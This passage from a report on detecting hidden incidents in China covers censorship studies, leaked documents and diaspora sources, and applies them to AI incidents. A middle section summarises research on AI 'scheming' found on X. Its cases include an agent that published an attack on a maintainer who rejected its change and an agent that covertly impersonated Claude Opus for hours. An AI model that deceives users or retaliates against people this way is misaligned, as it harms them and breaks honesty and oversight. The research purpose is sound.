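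Citizen Lab's program could have collected the new terms within an hour, but the report came out on 3 March, according to The Varsity (2020), a student newspaper in Toronto. By then Wuhan had been in lockdown for almost six weeks. The report was delayed because people had to notice the terms, translate them and decide what they meant. An automatic alert could shorten the delay considerably.

WeChat, China's most popular messaging app, is harder to test because it filters messages on the servers of its owner, Tencent. Citizen Lab sent the text of news articles between its own accounts and noted which messages failed to reach an account registered in mainland China. In January 2020 it found 132 blocked combinations of words about the outbreak, and in the first half of February it found another 384. Some referred neutrally to policies that state media had already reported. But because the researchers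 took their test texts from published news, they could not have found a ban on discussing an incident that nobody had reported.

Deletions on Weibo were rare in the same months. *New COVID-19 social media data release*, an announcement on the Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR) mailing list, counts about 1.2 million posts with outbreak keywords that Weiboscope collected between December 2019 and February 2020. Censors had removed 2,104 of them, or 1.7 per 1,000. Either they tolerated most of the discussion, or filters had blocked the most sensitive posts before anyone could copy them.

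### Counting protests from posts

Protests often follow incidents that officials have kept quiet, such as the poisoning in Jiangsu, and researchers have tried to count these protests from social media posts. In 2019 the sociologist Han Zhang and Jennifer Pan, one of King's co-authors, published CASM-China, a data set of more than 100,000 protests and other collective actions between 2010 and 2017. They trained one neural network on the text of Weibo posts and another on the pictures. The system first picked out posts about collective action, then separated street events from online campaigns.

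Zhang and Pan tested the system on posts outside its training data and compared the results with other protest data sets. They concluded that censorship did not substantially limit the number of protests it found. This is plausible, since a protest may produce dozens of posts and one surviving copy is enough to record it. However, the system found relatively few ethnic and religious protests, so the method may work worst where the police are strictest.

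Lu Yuyu and Li Tingyu, a couple in China, built one of the archives that researchers have used for comparison. They collected protest posts by hand and republished them daily. Police detained both in June 2016, and a court later sentenced Lu to four years in prison.

Freedom House, an American organisation that campaigns for democracy, started its China Dissent Monitor in 2022. The monitor combines social media posts with news and reports from civil society groups, and it counts strikes and small acts of defiance as well as demonstrations. It recorded 1,392 events in the third quarter of 2025, about 45 per cent more than a year earlier. Some of that rise may come from better searching, since changes in methods and staff can affect any such count.

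Freedom House lost much of its income and many of its staff after the US government froze foreign aid in early 2025, but its China Dissent Monitor was still publishing late that year. China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong organisation that had mapped strikes for more than a decade, largely from workers' own posts, closed in June 2025, citing financial difficulties and debt. CASM-China's published events stop in 2017. Old archives remain useful for studying the past, but saving new posts before they are deleted requires continued funding for the programs that collect them.

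Researchers can also lose access if a platform notices and blocks them. Zhu and colleagues had to open fake accounts and route their requests through about 300 connections on Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They did not publish deletions in real time, partly because they feared Weibo would block them. *Open Source* (Northrop, 2022) describes analysts of Chinese military purchasing who ran their program only during Chinese office hours and from Chinese internet addresses. The site they relied on still went offline a few months before they published.

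### What never reaches a collector

Weibo could stop a post before anyone else saw it. When Zhu and colleagues submitted sensitive phrases, Weibo rejected some and held others for review, in one case for more than five hours. It accepted others but showed them only to their author, who got no sign that they were hidden. In about two months, it also closed more than 300 of the roughly 3,500 accounts the researchers were following.

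Some people never post about an incident. Weibo has required users to register under their real names since 2012, so the police can find the author of a complaint. Fu and two colleagues judged in 2013 that the rule might have stopped some people from writing about politics. King and colleagues expected fear and self-censorship to be the most important gap in their data.

Many conversations about incidents take place in private groups that collectors cannot enter, and even there people are careful. *Q&A* (2020), an interview by the Committee to Protect Journalists, reports that when the Wuhan doctor Li Wenliang shared his concerns on WeChat, a contact warned him that their group chat could be suspended.

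Deletion is poor evidence that a post is true, because censors also delete false rumours. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, a rumour that iodine in salt protected people from radiation led shoppers in Zhejiang province to rush to buy salt. Censors heavily deleted posts about it, although the rumour was false and had nothing to do with the state. Better evidence comes from several people who do not know each other posting different pictures of the same place at the same time.

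None of this helps with an internal AI incident, which may have five witnesses, all with employment contracts.

### AI incidents that users posted first

The Xiaomi crash in Anhui on 29 March 2025 became national news after people who said they were the victims' relatives wrote about it online. On 1 April Xiaomi published a timeline from the car's data, which showed that the system had warned of an obstacle about a second before the driver took over and that the car hit the barrier at roughly 97 kilometres an hour. The posts had drawn attention to the crash within three days, but the evidence about the software came from the company that made it.

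In August 2025 a robotaxi from Baidu's Apollo Go service fell into a construction pit in Chongqing with a passenger inside, and residents filmed the rescue. On the evening of 31 March 2026 Apollo Go cars stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Passengers and drivers posted videos, and the police confirmed the stoppage and said a system fault was the likely cause. Anyone following social media accounts in Wuhan could have detected the incident almost at once.

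Incidents involving AI products are easier to post about because users see them on a screen, but they are harder to prove. In January 2026 a user posted screenshots on the social network Xiaohongshu in which Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao insulted the user in response to requests for help with computer code. Tencent apologised and said the replies were a rare abnormal output that no employee had written. Outsiders could not verify that explanation because they could not see Tencent's logs or reliably reproduce the replies. But when users complained in August 2025 that DeepSeek's V3.1 model was inserting a stray Chinese character into its answers, other people could run the model and check for the character themselves.

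### Searching X for misbehaving AI

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, has tried to find such cases systematically. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for signs of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that an AI system's developers or users did not intend. They also counted related behaviour, such as ignoring instructions. They searched X (formerly Twitter) for posts made between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI together with suspicious behaviour or a shocked reaction. Each post also had to contain an image or a link to a shared conversation, so that they could check more than the user's word.

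The search returned 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read each remaining post and its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. Shaffer Shane and colleagues instructed it to choose the lower score when in doubt and to assume an ordinary error unless scheming was the more plausible explanation. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more. Merging reports of the same event left 698 incidents. Of these, 516 scored exactly 5 and 30 scored 7 or higher. None scored 9.

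Most of the harm was small or reversible. The only incident to score 8 involved an agent that proposed a change to a widely used software library and, after a maintainer rejected it, published a blog post attacking him. In another case, an agent running Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, failed to start Anthropic's Claude Opus as the user had asked and pretended to be Opus for seven hours before it admitted this.

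To check the scoring, two experts and the model rated the same 52 posts. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the experts scored 0.70 with each other and the model scored 0.77 with their joint verdict. That is respectable, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues had picked the 52 posts to include good examples of scheming, which were very rare among the full 183,420. If the model wrongly gave a score of 5 or more to one irrelevant post in 200, it would produce about 900 false incidents, as many as the whole search found. The researchers reviewed the highest-scoring cases by hand, but most of the total depends on the model's judgement.

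The count rose 4.9-fold, from 65 incidents in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, so more complaining does not fully explain the increase. But new agents came out during these months, and more people let agents work on their files. Without knowing how many tasks agents performed, nobody can say whether each agent had become more likely to misbehave.

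The Centre now runs the search as a continuing Loss of Control Observatory with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's registry of incidents drawn from press reports, puts the number of incidents in July 2026 at over 300, nearly double June's. Eastern Eye (2026) gives more than 1,600 for the year so far, mostly from software developers using AI at work. The search can find an incident only if someone notices it, thinks it worth posting and is free to post it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that confidentiality rules keep many professional developers quiet.

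### Repeating the search on Chinese platforms

Much of the design would also work for AI incidents. Chinese users post screenshots of chatbots as readily as Americans do, and a language model can read the Chinese text in them. If censors still behave as King and colleagues found, they would have little reason to delete a programmer's complaint that an agent had wiped a folder. A program that checked for new posts every few hours might then be enough, at least until an incident caused public anger.

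Access would be the main obstacle. Shaffer Shane and colleagues could query X through an official interface that covered the whole platform. Weiboscope also began with an interface that Weibo provided, but a foreign team today would need the platforms' permission or accounts tied to real people in China, who might get into trouble. The team would have to search several sites, and it could not search the closed WeChat groups in which many Chinese professionals talk. It would also have to keep revising its keywords, because users disguise sensitive words. Zhu and colleagues found people writing the city name Qidong, where protests had taken place, with a hyphen or slash between its two characters.

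Following Chinese models abroad would be cheaper. Kimi's seven-hour impersonation came to light on X, and people outside China can use many Chinese models and post about them without Chinese censors seeing the posts. Researchers could also run Citizen Lab's WeChat tests with phrases about AI incidents, such as a developer's name with the words for "out of control". A new block on such a phrase would give investigators a date and a company to ask about, though it would not prove that anything had happened.

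Both options work only if someone outside the developer notices something. The agents on Tencent's cloud that probed Amap did nothing that ordinary users of the map would have noticed, so users had nothing to photograph or post.

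## Leaked documents

When an incident leaves nothing that passers-by could film, most of the evidence is in the records of the organisation where it happened. Outsiders see those records only if an insider or a hacker copies them. Unlike satellite images, leaked records can show what officials or managers knew and when they knew it. But they are easy to forge, so recipients have to check that they are authentic before relying on them.

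### How investigators check a leaked file

Investigators usually start with metadata, the information a computer stores alongside a file's contents, such as its creation date and author. They check that the dates fit the events in the text and that the people named worked at the organization the file is said to come from. Because metadata is easy to edit, forensic specialists also look for signs of ordinary use. Sarah Morris of Cranfield University examined leaked health files for CNN's *The Wuhan files* (2020). She found that the older ones seemed to have been in use for a long time, with room for deleted material, and took this as a good sign that they were authentic.

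Experts can check a leaked Chinese official document against the fixed templates such documents follow for headings, secrecy markings and seals. In 2019 ICIJ, an international consortium of investigative journalists, obtained papers on how internment camps in Xinjiang were run. James Mulvenon, who specialises in classified Chinese documents, told the consortium that the papers matched every template he had seen. This check weakens over time because each published leak gives forgers another model to copy.

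Investigators also compare names, job titles and events with public records, and they call people named in the files. Independent experts then judge whether the content is plausible. Experts are most useful when they have already seen the same document elsewhere, as one of the six who reviewed CNN's files had.

### The Xinjiang Police Files

An anonymous hacker unexpectedly sent tens of thousands of files to Adrian Zenz, a German researcher at the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation in Washington. The files came from police computers in two counties of Xinjiang, the region where China had interned perhaps a million Uyghurs and members of other ethnic groups since 2017. Zenz shared them with 14 media outlets, which published their findings in May 2022. The files included orders to shoot escaping detainees and more than 5,000 photographs of people in police stations and detention centres.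 Zenz calculated from the spreadsheets that over 12 per cent of minority adults in Konasheher county were interned or in prison.

Zenz (2022), in *The Xinjiang Police Files*, first tested whether the files agreed with one another. Each image's file name contained an identity number and the time of the photograph. He matched 4,989 of the 5,074 people photographed to entries in separate police spreadsheets. When he sorted the pictures by place and time, the same doors and marks on the wall appeared in pictures taken around the same time. Chinese identity numbers encode date of birth and sex, so he also compared the numbers with the faces. A few numbers were obviously wrong, about as many as he expected from real police records in the region.

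Outside records could confirm less. Zenz found 209 of the identity numbers in other sources, but 195 of those matches came from an earlier cache of internal files that he had collected himself. He argues that a forger would have used far more numbers that were already public. That is reasonable, but the small number of matches also means that he could check only about 4 per cent of the photographed people against other sources.

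The format check did not help with the most damaging texts. Transcripts of speeches by Chen Quanguo, then the Communist Party chief of Xinjiang, are plain Word documents without official formatting. Zenz found a state report confirming the date and title of one speech. For a speech by the minister of public security in the same week, ChinaFile points to a summary on a local government website that repeats key phrases from the transcript. Such records confirm that a speech took place, but they can't confirm an order to open fire, which officials were very unlikely to have published.

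The journalists ran their own checks. VOA's *Leaked Xinjiang Files Are Not Just 'Lies and Rumors'* reports that the BBC called the numbers listed for more than 150 police officers and officials, and several answered and confirmed their names and jobs. *Secret police files put a face to China's repression in Xinjiang* (Gutiérrez and Blanco, 2022) reports that a Uyghur businessman in Istanbul identified his wife, whose file recorded a 16-year sentence. Reporters also matched photographs of the camps to satellite images. USA Today cautioned that the group could not verify every file.

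Zenz acknowledges that someone might plant forgeries to discredit research on Xinjiang, but he thinks only the Chinese government could have produced so much material of this kind. The trivial details also count against forgery, because a forger with a political aim would have little reason to invent them. One file describes a young guard who switched off a camp's surveillance system so that nobody would see his chicken dinner arrive. This set off an alarm at the regional command, and he spent three days in confinement.

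China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the files as "lies and rumors" when asked whether they came from police servers. The newest files were more than three years old, and China had admitted in October 2018 that the camps existed, though it called them training centres. The leak therefore contributed little to detection, but it provided strong evidence of what happened inside the camps.

### Two leaks about epidemics

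Two leaks revealed health figures that differed from those China was publishing.

| Event | Public figure at the time | Internal figure | Time until publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| New COVID-19 cases, 10 February 2020 | 2,478 in all of China | 5,918 in Hubei province alone | 295 days |
| COVID-19 deaths in Hubei up to 7 March 2020 | 2,986 | 3,456 | 269 days |
| New infections in China, 20 December 2022 | 3,049 | About 37 million (estimate) | 3 days |

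The first two rows come from 117 pages of documents from Hubei's provincial disease-control centre, which CNN published on 1 December 2020. The source told CNN that they had worked in the Chinese health system and wanted to expose a truth that had been censored. CNN did not know how the source obtained the papers or why they chose those particular ones.

The gap on 10 February came mostly from different definitions of a case. Hubei had counted 2,345 new confirmed cases, which fits the national total. Its larger figure also included 1,772 patients whom doctors had diagnosed without a positive laboratory test and 1,796 suspected cases. Within days, China added the clinically diagnosed patients to its public count of confirmed cases. CNN found no evidence of deliberate concealment, and on two dates the public death toll was slightly higher than the internal one.

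The files also contained information that outsiders had not thought to ask for. In one week of early December 2019, Hubei had about 20 times as many influenza cases as in the same week a year earlier. In the first months of the epidemic, patients waited an average of 23.3 days between their first symptoms and a confirmed diagnosis. Foreign governments planning their own testing in February 2020 would have wanted to know about this delay, but they did not learn of it until that December.

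The leak of December 2022 was much faster. China had just dropped its strict Covid controls, and the National Health Commission met on 21 December to discuss the resulting wave. Bloomberg confirmed the minutes of the meeting with people involved in the discussions, as reported in *China outbreak looks to be world’s biggest*. The minutes included an estimate that 248 million people had caught the virus in the first 20 days of the month. The official count of symptomatic cases for the same period was 62,592, according to *Leaked notes from Chinese health officials estimate 250 million Covid-19 infections*, by Ritchie, Gan and colleagues. In Radio Free Asia's *Nearly 250 million people in China could have COVID-19, leaked document shows* (2022), a senior journalist in Chinese state media said that someone at the meeting had leaked the minutes in the public interest.

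The estimate may have been poor. Nobody explained how officials had calculated it after closing the country's testing booths. Airfinity, a British research firm, estimated a little over one million new infections a day, compared with the 37 million in the minutes. Authentication can establish that officials heard a figure in a meeting, but not that the figure was accurate. Days later the commission stopped publishing daily case numbers, as CNN's *China’s top health body stops publishing daily Covid case figures* reports.

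### Leaks from technology companies

On 16 February 2024 an unknown person uploaded to GitHub more than 500 documents from i-Soon, a Shanghai company that hacked foreign targets for Chinese government agencies. The files showed intrusions into government systems in the United Kingdom and across Asia over many years. Two employees confirmed to the Associated Press that the data were genuine, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *I-Soon GitHub Leak*. Will Thomas, a researcher at the data-centre company Equinix, found an internet address in the files that matched one in a 2019 Citizen Lab report on attacks against Tibetan groups.

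Employees repeatedly complained in their chats about low pay and long hours. Two China specialists, Mei Danowski and Dakota Cary, told KrebsOnSecurity that they suspected a disgruntled employee of the leak (*New Leak Shows Business Side of China’s APT Menace*, 2024). The leaker had planned ahead, opening the email account used for the upload a month earlier. Thomas also considered a rival contractor, a rival agency and a foreign intelligence service, but thought a vengeful former employee most likely.

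Internal messages can reveal that an intrusion was a mistake, which a victim's logs seldom can. In one of the chats, an employee tells his boss that the team has hacked a university on its latest list, and the boss replies that the university was not a target. If an AI agent from a Chinese developer broke into a foreign server, messages between the engineers might show whether anyone had told it to.

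The leak from Geedge Networks was far larger. The company sells censorship and surveillance systems, and its chief scientist, Fang Binxing, is widely called the father of the Great Firewall, China's internet filtering system. Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak* puts the total at about 600 gigabytes, including files from a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences that worked with Geedge. One archive of software packages accounts for 500 gigabytes, and the rest includes work logs, internal messages and source code.

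The Geedge Networks documents leaked in 2024, and nobody has publicly identified the leaker. Journalists and human rights groups spent most of a year studying them before publishing in September 2025. They found that Geedge had supplied Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar, and had tested new surveillance tools in Xinjiang, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025). Geedge had started work in Ethiopia around 2021, about four years before the findings were published. The investigators had barely examined the source code by then, and Ablove, Walker and colleagues analyzed it in *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak* (2026).

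Wu also noticed that staff and students of the laboratory appear by name in Geedge's record of code changes. Investigators could check the names in a leak from an AI developer in the same way, since its engineers often put their names on published papers and public code.

### The sabotage at ByteDance

The best-documented hidden incident inside a Chinese AI developer first became known through a rumour. In mid-October 2024, messages circulating in Chinese chat groups claimed that an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had sabotaged the training of its AI models, disrupting more than 8,000 chips and causing losses of over 10 million dollars.

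ByteDance responded on 19 October, confirming that an intern in its advertising technology team had maliciously interfered with the training of a research project and that it had dismissed him in August. It said the figures in the rumour were seriously exaggerated and denied any effect on its commercial products or its large language models. In November it sued the former intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about 1.1 million dollars) and a public apology. The company dated the sabotage to June and July, so the incident took about four months to become public.

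The exaggeration may have helped bring out the facts, because ByteDance had stayed silent for two months after the dismissal and the rumour of huge losses gave it a reason to publish a more accurate account of a smaller incident. Outsiders still depended on the company for the dates, the damage and the motive.

This was sabotage by a person, not a failure of an AI system, but it resembled an internal AI incident in that its effects stayed within the company's own machines. More people had reason to talk about it, however, because failed training runs waste weeks of colleagues' work and a dismissal attracts gossip. By contrast, an AI agent's failed attempt to bypass its controls might be known only to the few engineers who read the logs. If each person who knows of an incident has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one of 200 people leaks is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰,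 or about 87 per cent. With five people it is about 5 per cent.

### What a leaker at an AI company would risk

A Chinese employee who gave internal files to a foreign journalist could face prison. Since 2021, China's criminal law has punished illegally providing trade secrets to a foreign organisation or person with up to five years in prison, or more in serious cases. If the authorities treat the information as a state secret, the usual sentence is five to ten years. Especially serious cases can bring life imprisonment, or the death penalty where the harm to the state is gravest. In 2015 a Beijing court sentenced the journalist Gao Yu, then 71, to seven years for passing a Communist Party document to a website abroad, which a higher court reduced to five. An AI developer can also check who opened a file, so a small group of witnesses is easy to investigate.

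Insiders who report an incident through lawful channels report it to the authorities. In 2019 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for systems to reward and protect insiders who report serious violations and major hidden risks. In September 2025 the internet regulator opened 12387, a hotline for cybersecurity incidents. An employee's call might prompt an inspection, but outsiders would learn nothing unless the regulator chose to tell them. Many of the companies have no whistleblower policy, so their employees may have no internal procedure for reporting.

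American employees have more protection, though it is limited. A California law in force since January 2026 bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against staff who work on safety risks and report serious dangers to the authorities. It also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. In 2026, employees and senior executives of American laboratories publicly called for a slowdown in the AI race. Chinese companies have not faced the same calls, according to the Reuters review in The Straits Times. Even so, no OpenAI employee revealed the Hugging Face attack before the victim did. Staff warn about where AI is heading more often than they leak documents about a particular incident.

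The most useful document to leak may be the full account that China's rules require a company to give the regulator after a reportable incident. Copies would exist at the company and in at least one government office, in a format that experts could check. Both epidemic leaks were routine official paperwork of this sort. But an incident below the reporting threshold would produce no such account, so only internal chats and logs could leak.

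Leaked documents about an AI incident are easy to fake. An agent's log is plain text, which a language model can write in any quantity, and a commercial rival or a foreign government could gain from a false one. A careful editor would want evidence the forger could not control, such as a matching entry in the logs of an outside computer that the agent reached. If the agent never left the developer's network, there would be no such entry, and the editor would have to rely on a second employee willing to take the same risk as the first.

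## Doctors, academics and the diaspora as sources

Many people who would never leak a document will tell a friend, relative or former colleague what they have seen. If that person lives abroad or knows a journalist, the news can leave China. Such personal contacts helped carry news of SARS abroad in 2003 and of Covid-19 around the start of 2020.

### SARS and the teachers' chat room

In early February 2003 Catherine Strommen, a primary school teacher near San Francisco, was in an online chat room for teachers when a man in Guangzhou asked if she had heard about the sickness in his city. He told her that a friend who worked in a hospital had died, that the hospitals had closed and that the government was lying. In *Teachers.Net Chatroom Exchange Reveals SARS Outbreak*, Strommen recalls e-mailing Stephen Cunnion, an epidemiologist and former neighbour, on the night of 9 February.

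Cunnion searched the archives of ProMED, an e-mail list on which doctors and scientists share reports of unusual outbreaks, and found nothing. The next day he posted her message there and asked, "Does anyone know anything about this problem?" (Cunnion (2003), in *Pneumonia*). ProMED had about 24,000 subscribers in more than 140 countries. On 11 February, a day after the post, China's health ministry told the World Health Organization (WHO) about 305 cases in Guangdong province, according to *Early inklings about SARS* (2003).

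Strommen credits the post with prompting the WHO's inquiry, but there were other warnings. The same ProMED message included a Hong Kong government notice that its health officials had already contacted Guangdong about a pneumonia. The WHO's Beijing office also received an e-mail that day about a contagious disease that had supposedly killed more than 100 people in a week.

The man in Guangzhou was right that there was an epidemic, but wrong about its death toll and start date. Two weeks later he wrote that more than 1,000 people might have died and that the disease had begun around 8 February. The official report of 11 February gave five deaths, and the WHO later traced the first cases to mid-November 2002. Outside observers therefore took about twelve weeks to detect the outbreak, even though hospital staff in the province had been treating patients all that time. Chinese officials classed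 epidemics as a state secret. ChinaFile's *How the Chinese Spread SARS* describes a document that went unopened at first because nobody had the necessary security clearance.

### Jiang Yanyong's letter

By April SARS had reached Beijing. On 3 April the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, announced that there had been 12 cases and three deaths in the city. Jiang Yanyong, a 71-year-old surgeon at a leading military hospital, called colleagues at another military hospital, No. 309, who told him that their hospital alone had admitted 60 SARS patients, seven of whom had died. He faxed a signed statement to China's state broadcaster and a Hong Kong television station, but neither replied.

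The statement reached the foreign press through a mutual acquaintance. In Michigan Public's *My meeting with Jiang Yanyong* (2023), Susan Jakes, then a correspondent for Time magazine, recalls phoning a well-connected friend in Beijing on 8 April to ask if he knew any doctors. The friend, who had been about to call her, asked her to ring back from a safer telephone and then sent her the statement, a single page with Jiang's name and two home telephone numbers at the top.

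Jakes phoned Jiang and met him that afternoon. Before the meeting, another source let her listen in on a call with a relative who worked at a Beijing military hospital, and the relative's account matched Jiang's in nearly every detail. TIME's *Beijing's SARS Attack* (2003) reported that another doctor confirmed that officials had told hospital staff in March to keep quiet about SARS during the annual session of the national legislature. The duty officer at No. 309 would not discuss the matter. The magazine published the story that night.

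Rumours were already circulating that the virus was spreading in Beijing. Jiang added a number, a hospital and a name, so that others could check the claim. Doctors who had kept silent then came forward, mostly anonymously. They revealed that one hospital had moved SARS patients to a hotel and that another had driven its own around in ambulances until WHO inspectors left. On 20 April the government raised Beijing's official case count from 37 to 339 and dismissed the health minister and the mayor (TIME, 2003).

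Jiang's rank made him hard to dismiss, and for a while the Chinese press treated him as a hero. The following year he wrote to the leadership about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, whose victims he had seen in his operating theatre. The authorities detained him and his wife and kept him under surveillance, with varying strictness, for the rest of his life.

### Wuhan, 30 December 2019 to 11 January 2020

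The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*, a chronology written for the US Congress, gives the times of several early messages about Covid-19 to the minute. The table lists the contacts that carried the news, with times in China Standard Time.

| When | Who told whom | Their connection | What it added to what was public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December, about 4 pm | Ai Fen, head of emergency medicine at Wuhan Central Hospital, told a doctor at another hospital and several colleagues | Former classmates; workmates | A laboratory report that appeared to show SARS |
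| 30 December, 5.43 pm | Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at Ai's hospital, told a private WeChat group | Medical school classmates | The same report, a lung scan and a claim of seven cases from one market |
| 31 December, 12.59 pm | Marjorie Pollack, a ProMED moderator, told all subscribers after a tip from a regular contributor | Fellow members of the network | A translation of Chinese press reports |
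| 31 December | Taiwan's disease-control agency asked the WHO and its counterpart in Beijing | Official contact points | A pointed question, but no new cases |
| 3 January | George Gao, head of China's disease-control centre, told his American counterpart, Robert Redfield | Heads of partner agencies | Little, as Wuhan had announced an outbreak three days before |
| 11 January | Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, sent a file to Edward Holmes in Sydney | Co-authors | The genome of the virus |

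Li did not know Ai, yet he had her picture of the report less than two hours after she sent it. The report showed a false positive for SARS from a laboratory in Beijing. Caixin's *How Early Signs of a SARS-Like Virus Were Spotted, Spread, and Throttled* (2020) quotes a gene-sequencing expert who called the error a "small mistake". Other laboratories had already found a new virus that resembled SARS, but their more accurate results were shared only among companies, hospitals and officials. The false result spread because doctors remembered the SARS outbreak of 2003 and wanted their friends to protect themselves.

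Someone also leaked two notices that Wuhan's health commission had sent to the city's hospitals, each within about ten minutes of issue. Reporters at Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, called the commission's public hotline the next morning, confirmed that the notices were genuine and published a story at 10.16. A regular contributor then told Pollack about a Weibo post on the notices, according to the Quebec news site Pieuvre. Three hours later, Pollack posted a machine translation of the coverage on ProMED.

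Pollack's post came only 39 minutes before Wuhan's first public statement and already included a press report of the 27 cases that the statement announced. It added little information, but it reached people who could act on it. WHO headquarters learnt of the outbreak from ProMED rather than from China, and formally asked Beijing for verification on 1 January. In ProMED's *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2019), Pollack compared the online chatter to the rumours about SARS, though she praised the local government for being more open this time. Her praise was premature, as within four days the authorities had ordered laboratories to destroy or hand over samples and to publish nothing, and police had reprimanded Li.

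Taiwan's enquiry also began with the doctors' messages. Lo Yi-chun, a deputy head of Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control (CDC), later said he had seen screenshots of them on PTT, a Taiwanese bulletin board, early on 31 December. The agency e-mailed the WHO that day about at least seven cases of "atypical pneumonia", a term that many Chinese readers associate with SARS, and said the patients were in isolation. The WHO answered only that it had forwarded the message to experts. China's CDC replied that evening with Wuhan's announcement, which reported no obvious spread between people, according to Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare (2019).

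Taiwan CDC's *The facts regarding Taiwan's email to alert WHO* (2020) argues that any public health professional could have read the e-mail's wording as a warning of human-to-human transmission. The WHO has denied receiving such a warning. The e-mail did not explicitly give one, and it relayed the Chinese authorities' view that the cases were not SARS. But Taiwan acted on its own suspicion and began screening passengers from Wuhan the day it sent the e-mail.

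The genome gave outsiders evidence they could use without trusting anyone in China. Zhang received a sample from Wuhan Central Hospital on 3 January and had the full sequence by 2 am on 5 January. He warned the health ministry and sent the sequence to GenBank, a public database run by the US government, where processing can take weeks. Holmes had helped write the scientific paper but did not have the sequence. On 11 January he rang Zhang to ask if he could publish it, and Zhang agreed, as he recalls in TIME's *The Chinese Scientist Who Sequenced the First COVID-19 Genome Speaks Out*. Someone in Zhang's laboratory e-mailed the file to Sydney, according to AusDoc's *Professor Eddie Holmes*. Holmes posted it on Virological.org, a site for virus researchers, 52 minutes after receiving it (Powell, in *Sydney Uni's Edward Holmes made the critical move as Covid hit*).

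Holmes thought he could publish because he worked in a freer country. He told RNZ (2021) that scientists in China were under pressure because the health ministry wanted to control the information. There is a more innocent explanation for part of the delay. Literary Hub's *How Virologists in China Worked to Warn the World About COVID-19* reports that errors in the first SARS genome made some Chinese virologists put accuracy before speed. Gao's team had submitted sequences to another database on 9 January, but the Congressional Research Service dates their release to 11 January, after Holmes's post. They might have been released that day anyway, or his post might have prompted the release.

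The genome let laboratories abroad design tests and identify infected travellers, including some of those whose cases Imperial College used to estimate the size of the epidemic.

### Telephoning the police station

For two decades, reporters abroad have also phoned officials in China directly. The best known worked for the Uyghur service of Radio Free Asia (RFA), a broadcaster in Washington funded by the US Congress. A tip might come from an exile whose brother had stopped answering messages. A reporter would then ring the police station, the village committee or the brother's workplace and ask about him by name. Many officials hung up, but some confirmed the detention, and a few gave the reason or the length of the sentence.

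A reporter who calls an official is less likely to be hoaxed than one who relies on an anonymous caller, because the reporter chooses the number. The official may still be misinformed, boastful or eager to end the call, so reporters treat one answer as a lead and put the same question to another office, ideally without revealing what the first official said.

In January 2018 the security chief of a township in Kashgar told RFA that about 120,000 people were in "re-education" camps across the prefecture. He was a single anonymous source repeating what other officials had told him, and outsiders could test his figure only roughly until others obtained internal records. His figure was less than 3 per cent of the prefecture's population. The Xinjiang Police Files later showed that more than 12 per cent of minority adults in one of its counties were interned or in prison. The two figures cover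 different dates and kinds of detention, but the comparison suggests that he was not exaggerating.

Calls to officials also exposed a knife attack on a coal mine in Aksu, in western Xinjiang. The attack took place on 18 September 2015, and the authorities announced nothing at the time. Within a week RFA had reported it, quoting several local police officers, and RFA later put the death toll at 50 or more. The regional government confirmed the attack two months after it happened but gave a toll of 16, not counting 28 suspects whom the police had killed. No independent source has established how many people died.

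### Pressure on the people who talk

The authorities cannot easily stop a reporter in Washington from making calls, but they can detain the reporter's relatives. In 2014 police detained three brothers of Shohret Hoshur, the RFA reporter best known for these calls, and a court sentenced one of them to five years in prison. In early 2018 more than twenty relatives of his colleague Gulchehra Hoja disappeared into detention. Many families in Xinjiang asked relatives abroad to stop calling.

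Meeting in person has also become harder. Xinjiang's police began collecting residents' passports in 2016, and the Financial Times reported in 2024 that local governments elsewhere were taking passports from teachers and other public employees. China expelled at least 13 American journalists in 2020, leaving fewer people in the position that Jakes held in 2003. Since July 2023, a revised counter-espionage law has covered any documents, data or materials "related to national security and interests" but does not define those interests, so a doctor who sends a laboratory report to a friend abroad can no longer be sure that the law treats it as a medical matter.

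Two organisations that made such calls lost their funding in 2025. RFA dismissed most of its staff after the Trump administration cut off its grant, and stopped producing news at the end of October. Some broadcasts, including in Uyghur, resumed in early 2026, but reporters who leave take their contacts with them. China Labour Bulletin, which closed in June 2025, used to telephone local union officials after industrial accidents. Its founder, Han Dongfang, had interviewed workers by phone on RFA for years.

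### Whom foreign AI researchers know in China

Chinese and foreign AI researchers have closer ties than most of the people in these stories had. MacroPolo, an American think tank, estimated that 38 per cent of the top AI researchers working in the United States in 2022 had taken their first degree in China. Many presumably have former classmates at Chinese developers. Chinese and foreign researchers also write papers together. In 2024 the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing, co-wrote a *Science* article on extreme risks from AI with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Scientists from both sides have also met since 2023 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings that produce joint statements.

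The China AI Safety and Development Association has been a more official contact point since February 2025. It describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It is a network of universities and research centres linked to the government, and its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Its leading figures include Yao, Xue and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, find that it mainly represents China abroad and does not test models itself, though some of its members do. They suspect that the government supports it chiefly to take part in international discussions.

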